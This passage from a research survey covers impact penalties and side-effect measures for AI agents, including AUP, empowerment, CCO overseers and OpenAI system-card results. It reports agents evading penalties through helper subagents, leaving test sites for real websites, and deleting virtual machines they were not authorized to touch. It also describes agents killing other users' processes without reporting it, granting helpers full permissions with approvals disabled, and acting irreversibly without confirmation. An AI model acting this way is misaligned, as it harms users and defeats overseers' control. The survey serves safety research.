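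The measure's main purpose is to judge how capable an agent is. In WebArena, the researchers compared four models on four websites. On the sites resembling GitLab and Reddit and on a shop's administration pages, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shop's public pages showed no clear relation, possibly because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. Each of these correlations is based on only four models. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

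Two failures in these tests matter for side effects. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for real websites, mostly the real Reddit, in 41 percent of its runs. This raised its empowerment although it accomplished little. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they made up many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. A penalty on gains in empowerment would have discouraged the visits to real websites, as a designer would want, but it would also have penalized the harmless invalid calls.

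### Detecting a successful login

Song and colleagues also tested whether empowerment can show when an agent gains access. They changed the shop administration tasks so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and then log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, did both in 137 of 182 runs.

Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112) but not statistically significant for usernames. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figures are estimation errors. The estimator didn't need a definition of a password, which is an advantage over reversibility labels, which need a special rule to treat new credentials as important.

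This result is of limited use as a basis for a penalty. The agent had to log in to do its task, so high empowerment marked an action that was important but not unwanted. EELMA also scores an action using what happened afterwards, so to penalize the login in advance, a designer would need a language model to predict what follows, and its predictions would contain errors.

The mathematical link between empowerment and ability is also weakest for the most serious side effects. The researchers adapt a proof that empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward an agent can expect, averaged over many goals. The proof assumes that the agent's present state and actions don't affect its situation in the long run. That assumption is false if the agent can, for example, permanently destroy an archive.

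### Equal empowerment with different options

Krakovna and colleagues had already considered penalizing an agent for reducing its empowerment relative to the baseline in 2020. They objected that empowerment measures how many futures the agent can choose between, regardless of what they are. If an agent swaps the sushi on the conveyor belt for a vase and the vase breaks, its empowerment could stay the same, so the agent would get no penalty for the broken vase.

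The same thing can happen on a server. Suppose a user has four folders (a thesis, invoices, photographs and letters), and an agent opens each equally often. The agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If the agent deletes the thesis and creates an empty folder in its place, it can still open four folders, so its empowerment remains 2 bits. Relative reachability would register the loss, because every state that contains the thesis has become unreachable. An auxiliary goal that involved the thesis would register it too.

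Rewarding the agent for high empowerment would be no better, because the agent would then have a reason to stop people from using anything up. Krakovna and colleagues knew of no empowerment measure that avoided this. A measure that ignores which futures are available is useful for comparing agents, and perhaps for detecting a login, but it can't replace a list of goals in a side-effect penalty.

### Acting through a helper

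All the values so far measure what the agent itself could do. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can therefore escape the penalty by building a helper.

His post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives the example of a robot that has to get a button pressed at the far end of a long corridor. Glowing squares along the corridor give any robot the permanent power to teleport. The designer doesn't want the robot to become that powerful, so the auxiliary goal is to reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. If the robot moves nearer to a glowing square, its ability to reach the red button increases and it incurs a penalty. It starts two moves away from a glowing square, so it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves away from the nearest one.

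Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts. It stays two moves from a glowing square while it builds, so its own ability doesn't change. The first robot then stands still while the second walks onto a glowing square, teleports to the far end and presses the button. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline, whatever its helper does.

Switching the helper on could count as an effect, but the robot can avoid this by programming the helper to wait two turns before acting. During those turns the robot could still go to the red button itself, so its attainable value is the same as before. Inaction rollouts, which simulate a future where the robot does nothing, partly solve this problem. If the robot then really does nothing, the helper can't behave better in the simulation than in reality.

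With the ordinary inaction baseline, whether the penalty works depends on whether it applies to gains or losses in the robot's ability. A penalty on gains mostly fails, because a helper that the robot doesn't control adds nothing to the robot's own ability. The helper still must not do anything that would raise the robot's value, but Armstrong finds this restriction loose. A penalty on losses works. If the robot gives its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. It can avoid that penalty only by keeping control of the helper, which preserves the ability the designer wanted to protect.

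Relative reachability penalizes losses, while AUP also tries to limit an agent's power, so Armstrong considers relative reachability less damaged by the objection. Naiff and Goel agree, but add that an agent that gains enough power through a helper can do a great deal of damage and still keep its own options open. They note that the agent doesn't need to build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it.

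A tool-using agent can easily create helpers by scheduling a script, starting another program or sending instructions to a second agent. Suppose it starts a script that obtains administrator rights and doesn't share them with the agent. The agent's own account can do no more than before, so AUP's penalty on gains is 0. If the script later deletes the archive, the agent becomes less able to find old invoices, and a rollout long enough to include the deletion would count that loss.

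### Replies to the helper objection

Turner, one of AUP's inventors, accepted the problem in a comment on Armstrong's teleporter example. He called it the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement, though he thought a better definition of the agent's own power should be possible. He also pointed out that the example expands the robot's abilities, since it has to be able to program another robot. This is a fair point about gridworlds, but it is a poor defence for an agent with a shell, which can already write and run programs.

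Another reader suggested that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish helpers from people. On this view, a reliable measure would need to track who is responsible for what, much as parents are responsible for some of what their child breaks. Turner replied that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. But SafeLife contains no programmable helpers, so AUP's success there doesn't answer Armstrong's objection.

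Counting the helper as part of the agent is hard, because there may be no sensible way to say what a helper with fixed instructions "could" have done. Armstrong raises a similar problem when he asks what it would mean for a rolling boulder to have gone somewhere else. Part of this is easier in software, because an operating system can record which program started which, but the record ends when the helper runs on someone else's computer.

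A designer might instead use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. A helper that kept the agent's ability at that task low would then also hinder the task. But the penalty would no longer protect against ordinary side effects. In SafeLife, for example, the task reward ignores the green patterns, so the agent could destroy all of them without changing its ability to do the task.

A more promising approach is to measure features of the world instead of the agent's ability. If the penalty compares these features with their values under the inaction baseline, a file that a helper deletes counts as much as one that the agent deletes. Armstrong finds that helpers don't defeat this kind of measure. But the designer then has to choose the features, and AUP was meant to avoid that choice.

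Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure what other people and agents can still achieve. When the agent finishes, it receives its task reward plus a weighted average of the values others could get from the state it leaves behind. One version caps each of these values at its level in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In their example, an agent that keeps carrying a tool it no longer needs prevents others from working, so a considerate agent puts the tool back. If a script took over a server and locked the owner out, this measure would count the owner's loss, whoever started the script.

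The method needs a probability distribution over what other people might want to do, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has one. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, try to do without one by having the agent use its own experience. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child inside. The agent learns Q-values for random rewards and uses them both to penalize its own side effects and to estimate how good or bad another person's position is. It can estimate the other person's position because it was itself trapped in a vat during training.

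In one room, a vat with a person inside stood on the agent's shortest path. Without any extra terms, the agent smashed the vat on its way through and so rescued the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. Adding only the side-effect penalty reduced this to 0.3 percent, because the penalty discouraged the agent from breaking the vat. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in 99.8 percent of episodes. Random goals were enough for the agent to count a broken vat as a loss, but it needed a separate estimate of the other person's position to tell when the loss was worth it.

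## Language model judgements in place of auxiliary values

The methods described so far need records of many runs to estimate auxiliary values. A language model can instead read a proposed action and score it straight away. Two proposals keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace its Q-values. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* introduces Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which uses scores from weaker language models. Belief-based AUP uses the agent's own expectations about the next state.

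### Choosing an action with CCO

At each step, the agent considers a few possible actions and gives each one a utility, U, that reflects its own preferences. One of the options is always a baseline action, a₀, which the designer regards as safe. Several overseers then score every option, and the penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. This is AUP's penalty with scores in place of Q-values and the baseline action in place of the no-op. The software takes the action with the highest value of

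U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a)

and chooses the baseline if there is a tie. The formula has no SCALE term, because the method adjusts λ as it goes along.

Suppose a coding agent has written two patches for a bug. The thorough patch has a utility of 1, and the minimal patch, which is the baseline, has a utility of 0.25. Each of ten overseers scores the thorough patch 0.2 lower than the minimal one, so the penalty for the thorough patch is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The agent therefore prefers the minimal patch once λ exceeds (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375.

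The result would be the same if every overseer had scored the thorough patch 0.2 higher. AUP penalizes gains because an agent that gains abilities may be escaping control. But when an overseer checks patches for safety, a higher score means the patch looks safer, so CCO can reject a patch because the overseers prefer it. According to Overman and Bayati, the advantage of the absolute value is that the overseers only have to score unusual actions differently from the conservative one, without having to agree on what the agent should do.

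### Adjusting the weight

After each action, the software observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the user is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a bad patch (a loss of 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when one patch in 20 is bad.

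Suppose λ starts at 0, the agent faces the same choice every time, and the first two thorough patches turn out to be bad. λ rises to 0.57, so the software chooses the minimal patch. After 14 minimal patches, λ has fallen to 0.36 and the software tries the thorough patch again. Like a thermostat, the rule aims for a set level of loss rather than the lowest possible one, so a long run without losses makes it more permissive. In the rule's general form, λ can fall below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. The coding experiment described below prevented this by stopping λ at zero.

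Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 actions

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough for the baseline to win every choice. The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that an adversary has picked. If λ̄ is 0.375, as in the example, the average loss over 300 tasks is at most 5.75 percent.

The tightness of the bound depends on the overseers. If one of the choices had the same utility gap but a penalty of only 0.05, λ̄ would be 15 and the bound for 300 tasks would be 22 percent. If the penalty were 0, no weight would be high enough. The proof therefore requires a positive penalty for every option except the baseline. An appendix weakens this condition to cover only harmful options. Even so, the method can't stop a harmful action that every overseer scores the same as the baseline.

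### Two story games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text adventures in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, the player chooses among about five options. In Overman and Bayati's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and rated each option's usefulness from 0 to 10. Five overseers, all running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the options for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and loyalty.

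Separate calls to Sonnet counted each option's ethical violations in 13 categories. The baseline was the option with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. The agent therefore incurred no loss when every option had the same number of violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

| Method | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
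|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets. They were slightly too high for the 5 percent target, probably because 100 steps aren't enough for the last term of the bound to become negligible. Stricter targets also led to higher weights: in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, λ peaked at an average of 0.82 for the 5 percent target and 0.49 for the 15 percent target.

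The penalty with a 15 percent target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it reduced reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. The rewards are imprecise, with margins of 7 to 13 points in the first game and mostly 40 to 80 in the second.

Sonnet's counts determined the baseline, the loss and the reported violation rates. Always choosing the baseline therefore had to give a rate of 0 percent, and the other rates are only as accurate as the counts. A designer who had such a count for every option could penalize violations directly, without overseers, so the games are a better test of the rule for adjusting λ than of the overseers.

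### Reviewing patches

The second experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one each with a small, medium and large budget of tool-calling turns. In about half of the issues, the researchers secretly told it to plant a flaw in the large-budget patch. Ten Haiku 4.5 overseers each read the patch and four random files from the project, then scored how clean and safe the patch looked. The baseline was the small-budget patch, and the loss was 1 if the software chose a patch with a planted flaw.

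| Rule | Bad patches | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small-budget patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the large-budget patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO met its target exactly, but it gave up most of the large-budget patches' advantage. Compared with always choosing the small-budget patch, it solved 7 more issues and let through 15 bad patches.

The overseers' scores contributed little in this test, because a random rule would have done almost as well. If the software had chosen the large-budget patch for one issue in eleven, at random, and the small-budget patch for the rest, it would also have let through about 5 percent bad patches. It would have solved about 13.5 percent of the issues, only about two fewer out of 300. The same calculation for CCO's other targets, from 1 to 25 percent, gives a difference of one to four issues.

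Meeting the target doesn't require good overseers. Even random scores would give most options some penalty, and λ would rise after each loss until the software chose the baseline often enough to meet the target. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 5 percent target, the bad-patch rate was 7.1 percent with one overseer and 4.7 percent with ten.

The method's clearer strength is that it adjusts quickly. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with a majority vote of the overseers, whose passing score also adjusted to meet the target. When the share of issues with a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 percent, the bad-patch rate over the next hundred issues was 6.1 percent with CCO and 18.2 percent with the vote.

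### Scores for an action and values for what follows

A Q-value depends on what the agent could still do after an action. The overseers in these experiments answered other questions, such as whether a patch looked suspicious or whether an option in a story was honest.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the only backup of an intact customer archive. If the agent had an auxiliary goal of restoring the archive after a crash, AUP would penalize the deletion because the agent could no longer achieve that goal. An overseer checking whether the command fits a request to free disk space might well approve it. Another overseer might think ahead and object, but relying on an overseer's judgement doesn't ensure this.

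CCO accepts any numerical score, so a designer could ask better questions. For example, each overseer could estimate how likely the user would be to recover the archive after the action. Like AUP, this would require estimating future outcomes, which is difficult. Neither experiment with language models did this.

An appendix does use true Q-values, in a gridworld where an agent crosses a field without stepping on any of eight species. The species are common in summer and rare in winter, and the baseline is to stay put. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, choosing settings so that both had a violation rate of about 22.5 percent. CCO received a total reward of 70 and AUP received 62. In a winter test, the AUP agent waited up to 33 steps in one place and visited 19 cells, while the CCO agent visited 36. These results support adjusting λ when conditions change, but they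 come from a world small enough to compute exact Q-values.

The coding experiment couldn't test whether CCO preserves future options, because a patch for one issue had no effect on the next. In the story games, earlier choices affect later scenes, but the loss counted only the violations in the chosen option. An agent that closed off half the story without lying or hurting anyone would have had no loss.

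### Harmless baselines and visible losses

Both main experiments used an action as the baseline rather than inaction. One used a small patch, which still changes the code, and the other used the least harmful option, which still moves the story forward. In an earlier version of the coding experiment, the baseline was to defer the issue, which is closer to inaction. The software deferred 66.5 percent of issues with a 5 percent target and 21.1 percent with a 20 percent target.

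The proof also requires a baseline that never causes a loss, but stopping a database migration halfway could be the most harmful choice. Each loss would then raise λ and make the software more likely to stop again.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that finding a harmless baseline can be difficult, but they report that CCO coped with several plausible ones. They tried four in the coding experiment, with a target of 10 percent:

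| Baseline | Bad patches |
|---|---|
| The small-budget patch | 10.4% |
| The patch with the lowest penalty | 11.1% |
| The patch whose lowest overseer score was highest | 9.8% |
| The patch with the highest average score | 10.7% |

These results are less reassuring than they look. Since λ moves until the loss rate meets the target, any reasonable baseline should give similar rates. A poor baseline would be more likely to show up in the share of issues solved, which the comparison doesn't include. The patch with the highest average score could also have a planted flaw, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

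The software also needs feedback on its losses. In the coding experiment, the researchers knew which patches were bad because they had arranged the flaws themselves. In ordinary work, someone might notice a missing file months later. The proof still works if the delay has a known limit of D steps, which adds D/(t + 1) to the bound. The effect of random errors in the reported losses also fades if the errors average out to zero.

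Systematic errors in the reports persist. If people notice only half of the harmful actions, the software will hold the reported rate at 5 percent while the true rate is about 10 percent. Overman and Bayati note that in many settings, reports of losses will be rare or come from a judge that makes mistakes. They add that an experiment with planted flaws can't replace measurements from real use.

They also consider CCO less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls the average loss. Losses can't exceed 1, so if a broken web page counts as 1, deleting the customer archive can't count for more. The user would also have to accept that deleting the archive might be among the 5 percent. For such risks, they recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

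### Belief-based AUP

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent instead has a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Each auxiliary reward uᵢ gives a state a number between 0 and 1. With k auxiliary rewards, the penalty in the first version of the paper is

BeliefAUP = (1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

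where b′ is the agent's belief about the state after its action and E is the expected value under each belief.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. It is 90 percent sure that the folder contains only test data, but it estimates a 10 percent chance that the command will follow a link and delete a live project. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 when the project exists and 0 when it doesn't, the deletion lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1. A reversibility label can't reflect this kind of doubt. The penalty still depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is, and if the agent were wrongly 99.9 percent sure, the penalty would be only 0.001.

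Averaging over states can also hide a definite change. Suppose the agent thinks a firewall is equally likely to be on or off, and it flips the switch without checking. The expected value of "the firewall is on" is 0.5 both before and after, so the penalty is 0 even though the setting has changed.

The penalty is one of five parts of the agent's utility, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

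| Part | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for a person's approval instead of acting or switching itself off |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements |
| Low impact | Keeping BeliefAUP small |
| Task | Doing the job |

Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the task reward cannot outweigh the safety parts. If task rewards lie between −B and B and the smallest penalty above zero is c, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B at 1 and c at 0.01, it must be more than 200 times the task weight.

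This is much stricter than the original AUP, in which a large enough task reward can justify some impact. Here any measurable impact outweighs the whole task reward, so an agent whose auxiliary rewards included one for keeping eggs intact would have a strong reason not to make an omelette. Nayebi's February 2026 version suggests a possible remedy, which is to penalize only the impact above a chosen allowance.

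Nayebi also proves an upper bound on how often an agent will fail if it learns the five parts with small errors, but the bound grows very quickly with the length of the run. The proof works only for discount factors below about a third, unless the designer also clips the rewards. At a discount factor of 0.3, the bound for ten steps is about 73,000 times the bound for one step, so the errors would have to be tiny even for a short series of tool calls.

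### Expected features and attainable values

Belief-based AUP compares what the agent expects to be true after one step, while the original AUP compares what the agent could still achieve. The earlier example of a server with a rebuildable cache and an irreplaceable project shows the difference. The table uses one auxiliary reward for each item.

| Penalty | Delete the cache | Delete the project |
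|---|---|---|
| AUP, discount 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Belief-based AUP, reward for the item existing now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief-based AUP, reward if the item could exist within one step | 0 | 0.5 |

With the simplest rewards, belief-based AUP treats the two deletions alike. It can distinguish them only if the rewards already account for what the agent could restore. The designer would then have to calculate reachability, which is hard in a real system.

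The published version includes one auxiliary reward of this kind, the highest probability that a person or anything else outside the agent could switch the agent off within k steps while the agent does nothing. Nayebi sets k to 1, the strictest choice. This reward measures how attainable shutdown is for the people around the agent, but not how attainable other outcomes are. Another reward measures whether the agent's five-part utility is unchanged. The designer would have to add further rewards to protect a customer archive.

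Because the comparison covers only one step, rewards for existing files also miss delayed effects, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight.

### When the world changes by itself

In the first version of the paper, doing nothing leaves the world as it is, so the agent's current belief serves as the baseline. This "symbolic inaction" appears only in the penalty calculation, and the agent can't choose it.

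Suppose one auxiliary reward is higher when a folder has fewer files, and an accounting program is about to save the day's invoices there. If the agent reads an email while the program saves them, the new invoices lower the reward and the agent is penalized. It could avoid the penalty by stopping the program, which is the same kind of interference that the starting-state baseline caused in Sushi. The problem is smaller here because each comparison covers only what changes during one step.

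In the published version, Nayebi replaces this reference point with the stepwise inaction baseline. The invoices then arrive in both futures and incur no penalty. But the agent now needs a prediction of what would happen if it did nothing, which is hard for language models to make. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate this.

### Distances inside a language model

The first version of the paper also claims that current language models could supply the low-impact part with little computation, through "latent-space AUP distances computable in a single forward pass". A forward pass is one run of a model over its input, and the latent space consists of the numbers the model computes internally during that run. The method would take far less computation than simulating each action's consequences in words.

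Nayebi gives no formula for the distance. One could run the model on the conversation with and without the proposed tool call and measure how far apart its internal activations are. But the activations depend on the text of the conversation, which can be the same for a harmless deletion and a disastrous one. An ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the agent could return to the earlier state. For example, deleting a project and restoring it might give equal distances.

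The paper limits the claim to conversations of about 4,000 tokens. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data and a training programme that adapts as they learn. Nayebi reports no experiment to support the claim, even for short conversations. The published version and Nayebi's January 2026 slides contain no experiments either.

Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the abstract now calls the framework a "complete formal solution" for the off-switch game instead of an "implementable" one. The published version omits both the 4,000-token caveat and the claim about latent distances. Nayebi writes there that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves methods for learning the five parts to future work.

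Researchers could first test latent distances on pairs of conversations that end in the same delete command, where an earlier tool result shows a working backup in one and a failed backup in the other. If the distance were no larger when the backup had failed, it would be a poor substitute for attainable values.

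## Training models to avoid destructive and unrequested changes

The methods described so far all calculate something about an action before or shortly after the agent takes it. Some developers instead train the model to avoid destructive actions by habit. This training still requires most of the inputs to an impact penalty, but a simulated workspace makes them easy to obtain.

### A reward for leaving edits alone

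A coding agent often shares a folder with its user. If the user edits a file while the agent is working on it, the agent finds a change it didn't make and may restore the old version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that its Codex coding models attempted destructive actions more often when they came across a user's edits.

OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it didn't revert them. Reverting them is a form of interference, like taking the sushi off the conveyor belt.

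OpenAI gives no formula for the reward, but four of the five inputs have a counterpart in it, and the training doesn't need the other one:

| Input | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| State representation | The files that the simulated user edits |
| Baseline | Those files with the user's edits in place |
| Prediction of both futures | Not needed, because the check comes after the agent has acted |
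| Source of value | The assumption that users want to keep their edits |
| Weight | The size of this reward relative to the reward for the task |

Avoiding prediction saves the most work. In a simulated workspace, the agent can destroy the edits and lose the reward without harming anyone. But the reward covers only what the designers chose to check. An agent that left every edit alone but deleted an old backup would still receive the reward.

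### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI tests whether its models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions, with 1 as a perfect score. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own work after a long session without undoing the user's. A perfect result matches the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
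|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Such a habit can be narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test but preserved the user's work only 8 percent of the time when it had to clean up its own changes. OpenAI then trained its agents on that situation too, and GPT-5.5 did much better but still failed in over 40 percent of cases.

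Training doesn't account for all the improvement in the first column. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training with conflicting edits, plus a prompt telling the model to clarify conflicts with the user before continuing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and released its earlier models with extra cautionary prompts but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 on avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests.

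An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance, so the July card also reports how often a model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything. Each model did so 44 percent of the time. In roughly another 40 percent of cases, they left the user's data alone but didn't finish the task correctly.

In simulations of OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate remained low. In one real case, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted working folders. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed, whereas an authorized set allows only what it includes.

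After the release, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had wiped users' home directories in a few cases. The model had full access to the computer and was trying to redirect a setting to a temporary folder. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". A reward for respecting edits wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the model wasn't trying to remove anyone's work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much better results. Its tests use simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to make mistakes likely. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful outcomes, first without a confirmation policy in the prompt and then with one.

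| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8 / 8.0 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 / 7.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 |

OpenAI also simulated 54,218 of its own coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user wanted a helper that would run hourly and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Nothing was destroyed, but this is the kind of gain in ability that AUP is meant to penalize.

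Astra's reasoning also more often showed awareness of being tested, in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs compared with 2.8 percent. When OpenAI left out those runs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognized the test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Training on correct and incorrect calls

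*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes its training data and compares several methods. The researchers built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. Each tool is labeled as pure calculation, read, write or destructive. "Destructive" covers any action the agent can't undo, including sending an email.

The model doesn't normally see these labels. A program uses them to check a run by replaying its calls. A run fails if the agent made a destructive call without the user's confirmation, repeated a write such as creating an event, or changed data without first reading its current state, or if anything outside the task's goal changed.

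Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate a mix of correct runs and public examples of tool use. In the second, it also learned from pairs of possible next turns in a conversation, one good and one bad. Each pair had a label for one of 19 classes of mistake, such as deleting without confirmation, repeating a write or guessing missing information.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. Unlikelihood training makes the bad turn less probable, while direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the good turn more probable relative to the bad one. The control received extra training on correct runs instead of pairs.

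| Result | Untrained | Correct runs | Control | Pairs, unlikelihood | Pairs, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar office tasks | 52.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Success on harder office tasks | 51.7% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| Success in an unfamiliar shop | 74.4% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 62.9% | 67.1% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | 7 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 5 |
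| Success with ambiguous contacts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from training on correct runs, which reduced safety-rule violations on the harder office tasks from 0.15 to 0.004 per task. The preference pairs did not raise the success rate on any of the three task sets, and they lowered it on the harder office tasks and in the shop. DPO made the agent more careful with the shop's tools, but the agent's completion rate was about 17 percentage points lower than the control's.

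The ambiguous tasks involved two contacts with the same first name. The agent had to ask which one the user meant before changing anything, so even a correct guess counted as a failure. No version learned to ask, although one class of training pairs contrasted asking for missing information with guessing it. In one group of 45 meeting requests, a trained model invited the wrong person 22 times. Guessing was also the most common failure in SABENCH, which tested much larger models.

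The shop had 17 tools that never appeared in training. Success there rose after training on correct runs, but unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to 24 over 547 tasks. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with totals rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. The models had apparently learned to confirm before using particular office tools rather than before doing anything irreversible.

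The researchers tried to fix this by putting the labels in the tool descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the simulated runs. The total fell only to 19, still above the untrained model's 7. Labels are therefore not enough if the model hasn't learned to act on them.

### Other people's programs

An agent may also find that someone else is using what it needs. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 268 conflicts over 55 kinds of resource, such as disk space, graphics processors, database locks and meeting rooms. In each case, one task is already running when the agent receives another that needs the same resource. The agent has enough permission to stop the existing task but doesn't know whose it is.

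To make sure the conflict was real, the researchers checked that the new task worked when the resource was free, had problems while the existing task was using it, and worked again afterwards. They then tested 17 models in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, with no person approving each command. The agent was supposed to look for a way to finish the new task without affecting the existing one and, if there was none, to explain the conflict and let the user decide.

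The agent deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57.1 percent of runs. In 44.5 percent of runs, it completed its own task and the existing one failed. In 31.9 percent of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a graphics processor that another program was using to serve a language model. It terminated the program, started the job and reported only that training was running. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on OpenAI's test of destructive actions, but OpenAI's training concerned files that a user had changed, and this conflict involved a running program. An impact penalty would have registered the loss if its state representation included running programs.

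Every case contains a conflict, so these rates don't measure how often agents disrupt other work in ordinary use. They also combine results from strong and small models. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced takeovers but didn't eliminate them, and telling agents that they could stop local processes increased takeovers.

### Permission that spreads

A good habit can also weaken after release, without further training. Many agents now keep notes between sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how harmless notes affect later decisions. They first gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

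The agent then started a new session with its note and received one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, an optional check would have revealed a problem without involving the user. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

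In less than 1 percent of runs without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an irreversible action without asking or checking. With notes, the rate was 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 percent for Opus, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account after noting that it shouldn't ask for confirmation.

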